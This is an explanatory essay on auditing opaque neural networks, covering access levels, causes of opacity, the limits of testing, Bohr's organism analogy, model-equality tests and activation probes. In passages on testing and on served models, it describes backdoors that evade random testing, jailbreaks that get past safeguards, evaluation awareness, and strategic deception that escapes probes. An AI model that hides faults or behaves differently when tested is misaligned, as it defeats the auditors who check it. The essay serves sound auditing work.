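# Auditing opaque neural networks, and how opening a model can change it

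## Why a trained network is hard to audit when every number in it can be read

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination, by someone other than the system's builders or on their behalf, that ends in a stated claim about the system. Many audited systems are neural networks, which are produced by a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes out the rules the network follows. Someone with a copy of it can print all of these numbers, and every step of arithmetic between an input and an output, and still be unable to say what the network will do next or why. A system is opaque when people cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its parts, even with full access to them.

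To learn how a network works inside, researchers record its internal activity, remove parts of it, copy activity from one run into another, retrain it, or build a simpler imitation and study that. Some of these methods alter the network or the conditions it runs under, so an auditor has to ask whether a finding describes the original system or the altered one.

### What an audit has to establish

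*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. What an auditor needs to check these requirements varies considerably from one to another.

New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, and an auditor might report that a hiring tool recommended men and women at equal rates across 10,000 test applications. This is a claim about behaviour on tests, so the auditor can check it by counting recommendations, without knowing how the tool works. It covers those applications and, if the auditor sampled them fairly, others like them.

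Suppose a rejected applicant asks why. The auditor has to say which facts in the application produced the rejection, and equal rates don't show this. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. An explanation of a decision is faithful when it describes the computation the unmodified model performs, rather than another computation with the same output.

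Claiming that a model lacks something requires still more evidence. An auditor might claim that it has no hidden ability, such as writing working attack code when a user phrases the request in a certain way, or that it has no hidden aim. A hidden aim is an internal mechanism that pushes the model's outputs towards a result its builders did not intend, perhaps only in circumstances the tests left out. A claim that either is absent covers every input, including those nobody has tried, so a single counterexample refutes it.

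### Weights, activations and one run of a network

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a neural network as a function composed of many small functions, called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a factor, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function, which acts as a threshold. With inputs 2 and 3, factors 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. A common activation function replaces negative totals with zero, so this neuron's output is 0. If the first input were 6, the output would be 1.

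The factors and constants are the network's weights, which are fixed by training and determine how it turns input into output. The activations are the internal numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

Neurons sit in layers, and a run from input to output is a forward pass. In a language model it begins with a program that cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Every layer then computes a correction to the list and adds it on:

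h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the list that enters layer l, f(h(l)) is the correction that the layer computes from it, and h(l+1) is the list that enters the next layer. Each layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer. The function f contains blocks of neurons and also attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a next token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

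Over L layers, the update gives h(L) = h(0) + f(h(0)) + f(h(1)) + … + f(h(L−1)). An auditor can read off what each layer added in a given run, but cannot tell from the size of that contribution what the output would have been without the layer. Whatever layer 3 adds, for example, becomes part of the input to every later layer, and any of those layers may amplify it, cancel it or ignore it.

The numbers also have no labels. A programmer can name a variable "income", but a number produced by training is identified only by its position, such as the 4,017th entry in a list. A model with 7.6 billion weights is small by commercial standards, yet a person reading one weight per second, day and night, would need about 240 years to read them all.

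### Secrecy and opacity

An auditor's access depends first on the owner. Black-box access allows an auditor only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access allows an auditor to read, and usually to alter, weights and activations. It normally also allows them to train the model further and to compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Casper and colleagues place several kinds of grey-box access in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output.

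Casper and colleagues also distinguish outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor might have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or the reverse. When they wrote in early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. How much access auditors need is still disputed.

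When an owner keeps a system secret by refusing access, a contract, a court order or a supervised room with a locked-down computer can end the secrecy. None of these removes opacity, which affects the system's builders too. Designers know the training data, the algorithms and the design decisions, yet leading designers describe their systems as in some sense uninterpretable, according to AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, the abstract of a recorded talk. A developer who hands over the weights has therefore answered an objection about secrecy, but the auditor may be no closer to explaining why the model does what it does.

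### Where the opacity comes from

Writers have blamed opacity on nearly every feature of neural networks. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which features are enough to cause it, and first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when experts cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. If a doctor explains a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on a scan, that is the kind of explanation inference-opacity prevents, while "you have the same symptoms as earlier patients who had this" is the kind training-opacity prevents.

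He tests five properties that might make a model hard to follow by adding them, one at a time, to a model that everybody can follow and checking whether people still understand it. He starts with models such as a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities, one for each feature of the input.

Size can make a model inference-opaque. Nobody can keep track of a decision tree with a million nested conditions, although each condition is trivial. Training-opacity comes from incremental training, in which the algorithm learns from small batches of examples in a random order. The order affects the result, and usually nobody records it. On Søgaard's account, even a network with two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples have adjusted each weight in an order nobody recorded. Size does not cause training-opacity,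 because each number in even a huge naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data. Incremental algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the same model whatever the order are also not training-opaque.

The remaining possible explanations for why networks are hard to audit are inadequate, because people can understand other things with the same properties. Naive Bayes also computes with continuous values, and an income tax with a threshold is also nonlinear. A network's inner variables have no meaning assigned in advance, but people easily handle compound variables, such as mass as volume times density, when there are few of them.

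One objection is that a network has all these properties at once, and that the combination makes it opaque. Søgaard replies that other learning methods combine many of the same properties without being known for opacity, and that he has found no example in the literature of a model both small and inference-opaque. He offers the bold hypothesis that none exists, but concedes that he has no proof that size is the only cause. The hypothesis is partly true by definition, since "small" here nearly means "small enough for a person to follow". His test also adds one property at a time to a simple model, so it could miss a property that causes opacity only in large models.

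Pruning methods can delete 19 of every 20 weights in a network with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights then still has 50,000. If size is what makes a network hard to audit, a summary short enough to grasp must leave things out, and the more it leaves out, the less faithful it becomes. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* uses this trade-off to criticize mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims, in the words of Conmy, Nanda and colleagues (2025), to understand the "computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities". The essay warns that a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to take in. This is an objection to seeking a complete explanation, but an auditor with one narrow question may need much less.

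An audit concerns a particular network, and a general theory of how networks learn leaves open what that network has learned. A dissenting forum post, *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, argues that understanding of how networks work has improved significantly thanks to a mathematical theory of deep learning by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, but that theory is of this general kind.

Philosophers are still refining the concept of opacity, for example in Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025). Søgaard asks only how the weights arose from the data, while Stein and Raidl ask more broadly why training as a whole unfolds as it does, including puzzles such as grokking. They call the lack of an answer learning opacity. They trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting values of the weights, feedback in the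 repeated updates, and sensitivity to the training data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. This makes training records somewhat less useful to auditors, who can use them to find that a dataset contained something dangerous but cannot work out from them the mechanism that training produced.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the same task, one run's model carried the answer in a single attention head and another's in five. The two models scored 99% and 97%.

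### Why testing cannot settle a claim of absence

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an auditor cares only about prompts exactly 20 tokens long. There are 50,000 choices for each position, so there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts. Most are gibberish, but the auditor can't ignore those because people who attack models use gibberish too. Real prompts run to thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible prompts far larger.

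Random testing can still support a claim about how often a model fails. If an auditor draws a million prompts at random and finds no failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind cause one. But a failure rate is the wrong measure for a hidden fault. Somebody could train the model to misbehave whenever a certain five-token phrase appears. The phrase can start at 16 places in a 20-token prompt, and a random prompt of that length contains it about once in 2 × 10^22 draws. At a billion prompts a second, the auditor would wait on average more than 600,000 years for the first hit.

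In practice, testers try prompts that resemble known attacks or likely misuse rather than drawing them at random, and they often find something. Casper and colleagues observe that testers have to rely on such heuristics because there are so many possible inputs. They also observe that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors like the five-token phrase, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A clever search raises the chance of finding a fault that exists, but when it finds nothing, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model has no fault or the search missed it.

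He and colleagues give a formula for this limit. A procedure that is sure to end in a valid certificate needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, where α is the risk of error the auditor will tolerate and D* is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Suppose an auditor tests a flawless model on random 20-token prompts, records only pass or fail, and sets α at 5%, so that log(1/α) is about 3. To certify that fewer than one prompt in a million fails, the auditor needs at least about three million trials, because D* is about one millionth. To certify that no prompt fails, the auditor needs at least about 3 × 10^94 trials, because the nearest falsifying model fails on a single prompt and D* is about 10^−94.

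When D* is exactly zero, no number of trials can distinguish two networks. He and colleagues built a pair of small networks, one in which the input signal reaches the output through all the other units and one in which it travels along a single path. The two have identical input-output behaviour at the moment when the output appears, so an experimenter who only sets inputs and reads outputs at that moment can never tell which network is being tested. Recording one interior unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. This is the plainest argument for looking inside, but recording most of a network may not be enough. In a related experiment that left just one unit unrecorded, networks with very different internal organisation produced the same data.

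### Pomerleau's driving network

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem on the road in 1991, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He had built a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from a human driver's example. The network was tiny, with 4,950 connections. According to *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, a camera image of 30 by 32 points fed five hidden units, which fed 30 outputs for the possible steering directions.

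Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that on each trip Pomerleau trained the system for a few minutes in a Humvee and then let it drive. All seemed well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Back in the laboratory, he found the cause only after extensive testing with different visual stimuli. The network's steering had depended on the grass along the roadside, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted it.

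Pomerleau missed this fault even though he owned the weights, had written the program and had done the driving from which the network learned. The network had steered well on earlier trips, presumably because those roads had grassy edges, so the trips did not reveal its dangerous dependence on the grass. He could not have tested every possible image, because there would be about 10^289 of them even if each point were only black or white. The tests that exposed the dependence came after the swerve, when Pomerleau knew there was a fault to look for.

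In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) maintains that networks "are not just black boxes" and describes a method for analysing what each hidden unit does. One unit, in a network trained on a single-lane road, had strong positive connections from a road-shaped region on the left of the image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn. With only five hidden units, a person can draw a map of these connections for each one, which fits Søgaard's view that small networks can be understood by inspection. The map shows which part of the image drives the unit, but not whether asphalt or grass supplies the pattern there. To find that out, Pomerleau had to vary the images and watch the steering.

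## The comparison with a living organism, and what copying a model changes

Pomerleau could test his network on one altered image after another without changing any of its weights. A biologist who wants to know how an animal works may have to cut it open, and the animal may then stop doing what the biologist wanted to explain. People who compare neural networks with organisms often have this difficulty in mind. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the best-known statement of it.

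### Bohr's argument in "Light and Life"

Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, spoke at the opening of a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen in August 1932. His subject was whether physics can explain life. In the printed lecture, Bohr (1933), in *Light and Life*, warned that atomic phenomena do not resemble living organisms any more closely than ordinary physical effects do. His argument concerned what people can observe, and under which conditions. Bohr (1937), in *Causality and Complementarity*, restated it for scientists from other fields, and its steps are these:

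1. A physicist who measures an atomic particle interacts with it and cannot subtract the interaction afterwards. Rods and clocks that fix the particle's position exchange an unknown amount of momentum with it, while an experiment that accounts for its momentum cannot follow its position in detail.
2. The results of these two experiments do not combine into one picture, yet a full account needs both. Bohr called such results complementary.
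3. Anyone who hopes to explain life by physics must go down to the level of atoms.
4. An experiment that followed an organism's atoms as exhaustively as physics allows would be "incompatible with the maintaining of the life of the organism".
5. Biologists must therefore take the existence of life as a starting point that they cannot analyse further. Physicists do the same with the quantum of action, a constant that sets the scale of atomic processes and that classical physics cannot explain.

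To keep an organism alive, an experimenter has to leave some of its physical conditions uncertain. In the 1932 lecture quoted in *Quantum Uncertainty, Quantum Play, Quantum Sorrow*, Bohr suggested that "the minimal freedom we must allow the organism" is just large enough to keep its ultimate secrets hidden.

Bohr described a separate obstacle to applying physics to organisms. The methods of physics apply only to systems whose parts an investigator can specify, but living things constantly take in and give off matter, so nobody can say exactly which atoms belong to an organism.

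Bohr nevertheless held that organisms obey the laws of physics. He was not a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain a special non-physical force, and he called physical and chemical methods the "sole and inexhaustible source of information about biological phenomena". He softened his wording with time. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) records that in his last public address, thirty years after the first, he spoke of "the difficulties of keeping the organisms alive" under such experiments and said only that life "might be taken as a basic fact".

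The argument is weak where it infers that an organism can't be explained because examining it in full detail would kill it. Even if nobody can follow all the atoms of a living bacterium, biologists can kill one bacterium now and a similar one a minute later, and infer from the remains what happened in between. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* raises another difficulty, which is that once a biologist has declared life a primitive fact, it is hard to imagine how more fundamental physical principles could ever explain it.

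### What biology made of the argument

Max Delbrück, then a young physicist, attended the 1932 lecture. Sloan (2023) reports in *Misreading biological complementarity* that Delbrück always gave it as his reason for moving from physics into biology, where he studied the viruses that infect bacteria.

At first, experiments on viruses seemed to support Bohr. Delbrück (1949), in *A Physicist Looks at Biology*, reported that nobody had seen a gene reproduce except inside an intact, working cell. One virus particle enters a bacterium, and twenty minutes later several hundred identical particles may come out. Doermann had found a way to break bacteria open before the twenty minutes were up. During roughly the first half of that period he found no active virus particles, although at least one had gone in. When two related viruses infected the same bacterium, the first complete particles to appear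 already mixed the traits of both as often as the final particles did. The reproduction that Delbrück wanted to observe seemed to have happened before any complete new particles appeared.

Four years later James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA, which explains how a gene can serve as the pattern for its own copy. They relied on chemistry and on X-ray pictures of DNA that other researchers had extracted from cells, so the organisms it came from were already dead. Delbrück later called the copying mechanism "a ludicrously simple trick", according to *Quantum Uncertainty, Quantum Play, Quantum Sorrow*.

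The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought this settled the question. In *Light and life*, Stent (1989) concluded that Bohr had been wrong to think that biologists must kill an organism to study it at the atomic level and that doing so would hide the secrets of life from them.

It is less clear whether Stent refuted what Bohr meant. According to Sloan, Bohr complained more than once that nobody had understood his argument correctly, and scholars still disagree about it. The philosopher Daniel McKaughan thinks Bohr was writing about two kinds of description. A mechanistic description of a heart traces forces and chemical reactions, while a teleological one explains the heart by its purpose of moving blood. On McKaughan's reading, Bohr held that each description excludes the other and that a full understanding of life needs both. McKaughan thinks the usual story, in which Bohr sent Delbrück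 to look for new laws of physics, was influenced a good deal by a later book, Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944).

Bohr's later essays support McKaughan. In *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr wrote that the mechanistic and purposive attitudes "are not contradictory points of view" but complementary ones. The double helix does not refute that, since biologists who know the structure of DNA still ask what a gene is for. But Bohr also wrote plainly that a full atomic experiment would kill the organism, and Stent has the stronger argument about what follows from that for biology.

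### Black boxes, from psychology to AI

Some investigators have chosen not to open the system they study. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2024), in *Black Boxes that Curtail Human Flourishing are no Longer Available for Use*, describe how behaviourist psychologists treated people as black boxes. The behaviourists wanted a science that attributed to people only what others could publicly check, so they stopped referring to consciousness, the self and the unconscious, and explained behaviour only by stimuli and responses.

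W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the engineer's version of this problem. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Ashby imagined an engineer with a sealed box that has terminals for input and output. The engineer may apply any voltages or shocks, records what comes out, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby saw the same problem in a clinician who tests a patient with brain damage and tries to work out from the responses which mechanisms are at fault. Someone with only a record of inputs and outputs may learn to predict the box very well and still be unable to tell which mechanism it contains, like an experimenter who can study He and colleagues' pair of networks only from outside.

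Unlike the engineer, who cannot open the box, and the behaviourist, who sees no need to, an auditor who holds a model's weights can open it, and has reason to because testing has limits. The term "black box" can hide this. Murphy and Largacha-Martínez object that the label removes algorithms from scrutiny, as if their workings lay in the realm that the philosopher Immanuel Kant placed beyond all human experience. They argue that retracing what a complex system does is slow and tedious, but that the system is still accessible. They suspect that the obstacle is often money, and give the example of documenting training data, an expense that designers prefer to avoid.

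Murphy and Largacha-Martínez have a point that calling a model a black box can be an excuse. A company that tells a regulator this may mean only that nobody has paid for the investigation. But they also draw on Nietzsche to claim that humans can comprehend anything they invent. This does not follow for a trained network, because people wrote the program that produced the weights, not the weights themselves. Even something people did write can be too large for anyone to follow, as Søgaard's decision tree with a million conditions would be.

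In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, because its parts took on their roles in training without a programmer planning those roles. The methods they propose come from the life sciences. Researchers break a capacity down into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the system, alter parts experimentally to test the assignment, and then try to put the pieces back together.

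Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image would highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

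Kästner and Crook admit that such work takes more time and labour than running a ready-made explanation tool. They also want an account of how a whole system works, whereas the CLIP neurons explain one kind of error, which might be enough for an auditor with a narrow question. Borrowing biology's methods does not commit anyone to Bohr's conclusion, since biologists have explained a great deal with them, often using organisms they had killed.

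### Stopping, copying and restoring a network

Bohr's argument depends on the claims that fine measurement disturbs an organism and that enough of it kills the organism. Neither claim is true of a network running on an auditor's computer.

Activations are numbers in a computer's memory, and copying a number doesn't change it. A program can therefore record the activations during an ordinary run without changing what the network computes. If a model has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, saving the list after every layer means saving 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the saved numbers for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 262 megabytes, which a laptop can hold.

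The auditor can also stop the run after layer 12, save the state and resume a week later. Unlike an organism, which has to keep metabolizing, a network remains the same network even when nothing is running.

A model's weights file is a string of bits, so it can be copied exactly. An auditor can check a copy by computing its hash, a short code derived from the whole file that will almost certainly change if even one bit differs. The auditor can undo any deletion, even one that removes a thousand neurons and ruins the model, by reloading the original file. The auditor can also give the same input to the damaged copy and the intact one, whereas a neurologist studying a patient with a brain lesion has no intact copy of that patient to compare.

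Reloading a model's file repairs damage to it as an object of study, but could not undo a moral harm. Only a being with interests can be morally harmed. Some philosophers think a network could have interests, because experience may depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Others reply that a network has no body to keep alive and no needs of its own, so nothing can go well or badly for it.

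An auditor can thus have a complete record of a network's parts while it works normally, which Bohr thought impossible for an organism. The network is still opaque, so Bohr's explanation for the secrets of life, that observation destroys what it is meant to observe, cannot explain its opacity. All the facts are available, but there are so many that they are hard to make sense of.

The comparison holds up better for origins. Delbrück wrote that every living cell carries the experience of a billion years of experimentation by its ancestors, and that nobody should expect to explain "so wise an old bird" in a few words. Training is much shorter, but it also leaves behind parts whose uses nobody planned or labelled. Kästner and Crook base their case for biological methods on this similarity, and the ease of copying a model does not weaken it.

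### What a copy of the weights leaves out

Bohr's remark about metabolism applies to AI systems better than his remark about killing. Atoms pass in and out of an organism, so its boundary is uncertain. A weights file has an exact boundary, but the public usually uses it through a service that a company has built around it, and the company can change parts of that service at any time.

Much of what surrounds the weights is text, which an auditor who tests only the weights leaves out. Operators usually place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. A model might refuse a question about drug doses when the auditor sends it alone, but answer it when the system prompt says that all users are hospital pharmacists. Some services also insert notes from earlier conversations into later ones, so two people who type the same question may send the model different inputs.

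Tools change what a model's output can do. If a model writes "delete all files in this folder", a computer will delete the files only if a program passes it that output as a command. A search tool also brings in outside text, some of which strangers may have written to manipulate the model.

Safeguards can make the service look safer than the copy. Many companies run separate filters that block certain requests before they reach the model, or certain answers before they reach the user. An auditor may find that the bare weights produce instructions for making a poison, but the service may block those instructions. The finding becomes urgent if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run them without the filters.

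A change in numerical precision is easier to overlook. Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. A model with 7.6 billion weights fills 15.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.8 gigabytes at 4 bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Most weights therefore change slightly, and the outputs may change too.

Even identical weights can give different results on different machines, because computers round after each addition. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, since the format cannot hold 10^16 + 1 and rounds it to 10^16. Doing the subtraction first, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1, gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may therefore compute slightly different activations. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the two texts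 then diverge.

Finally, the company may update the model. After fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights, the service runs a different file, possibly under the same name. The auditor can still use the copy to answer questions about the old model.

### Checking that the served model is the audited one

If the owner lets an inspector onto the servers, the inspector can compare the served file's hash with the audited file's. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but not that the service uses that file for every request. Most people who depend on an audit can only send prompts and read the answers.

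Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a check for people in this position. It applies to models that companies serve through an API, a connection over which other programs send prompts and receive text. Without telling their customers, providers may quantize the weights, fine-tune them, set the sampling wrongly, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets software recognise the text later.

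A single answer settles little, because language models usually pick each token partly at random and two runs of one model will differ. The auditor therefore collects several completions of each prompt from a trusted reference copy, and as many from the service with the same settings. The next step is to compare completions of the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. With S for the average count, the test computes a distance:

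D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

If the service runs the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to 0. Suppose two completions from the reference agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from each agree at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6.

To test whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the completions together, deal them into two piles, compute D for the piles, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service and the reference differ.

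Gao and colleagues first tried the test on alterations they had made themselves. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts and drew an average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Across several kinds of quantization and a watermark, the test detected the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected the change much less often when the model had only been converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, which took 42 updates of the weights. It did so even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages, so fine-tuning on one subject had changed the model's output on another.

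They also tested whether the method would detect a provider swapping one model for another. Among 13 models, it detected every swap in every trial, except within Meta's Llama family. There it detected swaps such as those between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and each of these offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31, at a cost of less than a dollar each. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 31 faithful endpoints would have produced one or two. Some of the flagged endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Providers and models have changed since, so the count does not estimate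 how common the problem is now, but it shows that a familiar model name was a poor guarantee that a service was running the published model.

A flag does not show what changed or whether it matters. Quantization might invalidate a finding about rare arithmetic errors but not one about hiring discrimination. The auditor has to repeat the relevant part of the audit on the service to find out.

A pass is even weaker evidence. At the sample sizes above, the test would miss an alteration of median difficulty about 23% of the time. It also compares outputs only on the prompts the auditor chose. If a provider had added a backdoor, 25 passages from Wikipedia would almost certainly not contain the phrase that triggers it. A provider who recognised the test prompts could also send them to the audited model and send everyone else's requests to a cheaper one, so auditors have reason to vary the prompts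 and make them look like ordinary traffic.

The test also needs a reference. Anyone with enough computing power can run published weights, but the weights of most leading commercial models are secret. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can be the same service at an earlier date. An auditor could store a few hundred completions on the day of the audit and let others compare later samples with them. This would reveal changes after that day, but not whether the service already differed from the weights the auditor had examined, so the auditor should also compare those two on the day of the audit. The reference must use the service's own system prompt and settings, or the test will detect a difference unrelated to the weights.

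### How opening a model can alter it

An auditor with an exact copy of a model can open the copy without risk to the original. But if opening the copy changes it, the findings may not be true of the original.

| What the auditor does | What changes | How to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the weights or records activations | Nothing in the computation, apart from possible rounding differences | Compare the outputs with those of a run without recording |
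| Makes an intervention, a deliberate change to activations during a run | The rest of that run | Repeat the run without the change, and check whether the altered activations lie in the natural range, the set of states that the model reaches on ordinary inputs |
| Retrains the model | The weights, and possibly behaviour on any input | Compare it with the original, including on subjects that the new training did not cover |
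| Studies a substitute model, a more readable imitation | The object of study, while the original stays as it was | Give both models new inputs, and make matching interventions in both |
| Gives the model inputs that contain signs of a test | Behaviour on those inputs, if the model responds to such signs | Compare it with behaviour on inputs that resemble ordinary use |

An intervention can affect a model's output after it ends. Suppose the auditor silences one neuron during a single forward pass, and the highest-scoring token changes from "yes" to "no". The program adds "no" to the text, and every later pass takes that word as input, so the intervention can affect the rest of the text even though the neuron is working again. Restarting from the original text removes the effect, because the weights never changed.

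Using a substitute model carries a different risk, since the auditor does nothing to the original. The auditor could mistakenly present a finding about the substitute as a finding about the model that people use.

Exact copies do not prevent a model from responding to being examined. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they detect that they are probably being tested, whether or not their output mentions it, and they may behave differently as a result. Making more copies of such a model does not help, because they all have the same weights and a prompt that reveals the test to one will reveal it to the others.

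## Reading internal activity without altering it

An auditor can record a model's activations and study them without changing the run. The auditor can still misread them, and some interpretation tools make misreading more likely than others.

A recording covers only the prompts that the auditor ran. If none of them contained a backdoor's trigger phrase, the recording won't contain the activations that produce the misbehaviour. Reading activations helps most when the auditor already has a run to explain, such as one that ended in a strange answer.

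### Linear probes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The auditor collects 2,000 statements, labels each one, runs them all through the model and saves the list of activations, h, at one layer and at the last token of each statement. A linear probe consists of a list of factors, w, and a constant, b, which the auditor fits so that the score

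s = w·h + b

comes out positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Here w·h is a weighted sum like the one a neuron computes. If h is (2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, 1, −0.2) and b is 0.3, then s = 1 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, and the probe classifies the statement as false. The auditor fits the factors on 1,500 of the statements and tests the probe on the other 500.

If the probe gets 95% of those 500 right, where guessing would get about half, the layer carries information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. Suppose the seventh activation records whether a text is in French, but every later layer multiplies that activation by zero. A probe could identify French perfectly even though the activation has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether a model uses some information, an auditor has to change it during a run and watch the output.

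The probe may also have learned something other than what its labels describe. If most of the true statements were about geography and most of the false ones about chemistry, a probe that detected only the topic would score well on all 2,000. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and so do very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. Auditors can guard against this by testing a probe on material that differs from its training examples in topic, style and length.

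A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. Suppose two activations, x and y, are each either 0 or 1, and the auditor wants to know whether they differ. The two values determine the answer, but no linear probe can compute it. The probe's score, px + qy + b, would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so p + b > 0 and q + b > 0, and adding these gives p + q + 2b > 0. The score would also have to be negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b < 0 and p + q + b < 0, and adding these gives p + q + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first result.

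### The Jacobian lens

A probe detects only what the auditor trained it to detect. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can use a lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the multiplication that normally follows the last layer, as if the run had ended early. This method assumes that a pattern of activations means the same thing in every layer, which is false for early layers, so the words it produces there make no sense.

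In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They build it separately for each layer:

1. They run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its training text.
2. For each prompt, they calculate how a tiny change to each activation at the chosen layer would change each activation after the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. Gradients supply these rates of change, so nobody has to make the change itself.
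3. They average the rates over all tokens and prompts. If a rate is 2 in one prompt and −1 in another, for instance, the average of the two is 0.5. The result is a square table of averages, J.

To read a new activation list h, the auditor computes

scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm rescales the list to a standard size and W is the model's own final multiplication. Each token in the vocabulary gets a score, and the auditor looks at the top of the ranking.

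The rates from one prompt reflect both the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word and the particular way the model uses the activation in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency, so a reading shows which words an activation tends to bring about, now or later in the text, across ordinary contexts. This is better evidence of how an activation can affect the output than a probe gives, but it does not show what the activation did in the run under study.

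The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", and it counted to five. As the model counted, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. This suggests that the model was tracking its progress. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked highly, but they are weaker evidence of anything unusual, because a prompt that mentions introspection would be expected to activate related words.

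The lens can identify only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, which rules out many names and phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to a minority of token positions whose gradients corrupt the average. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

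### Sparse autoencoders as readers

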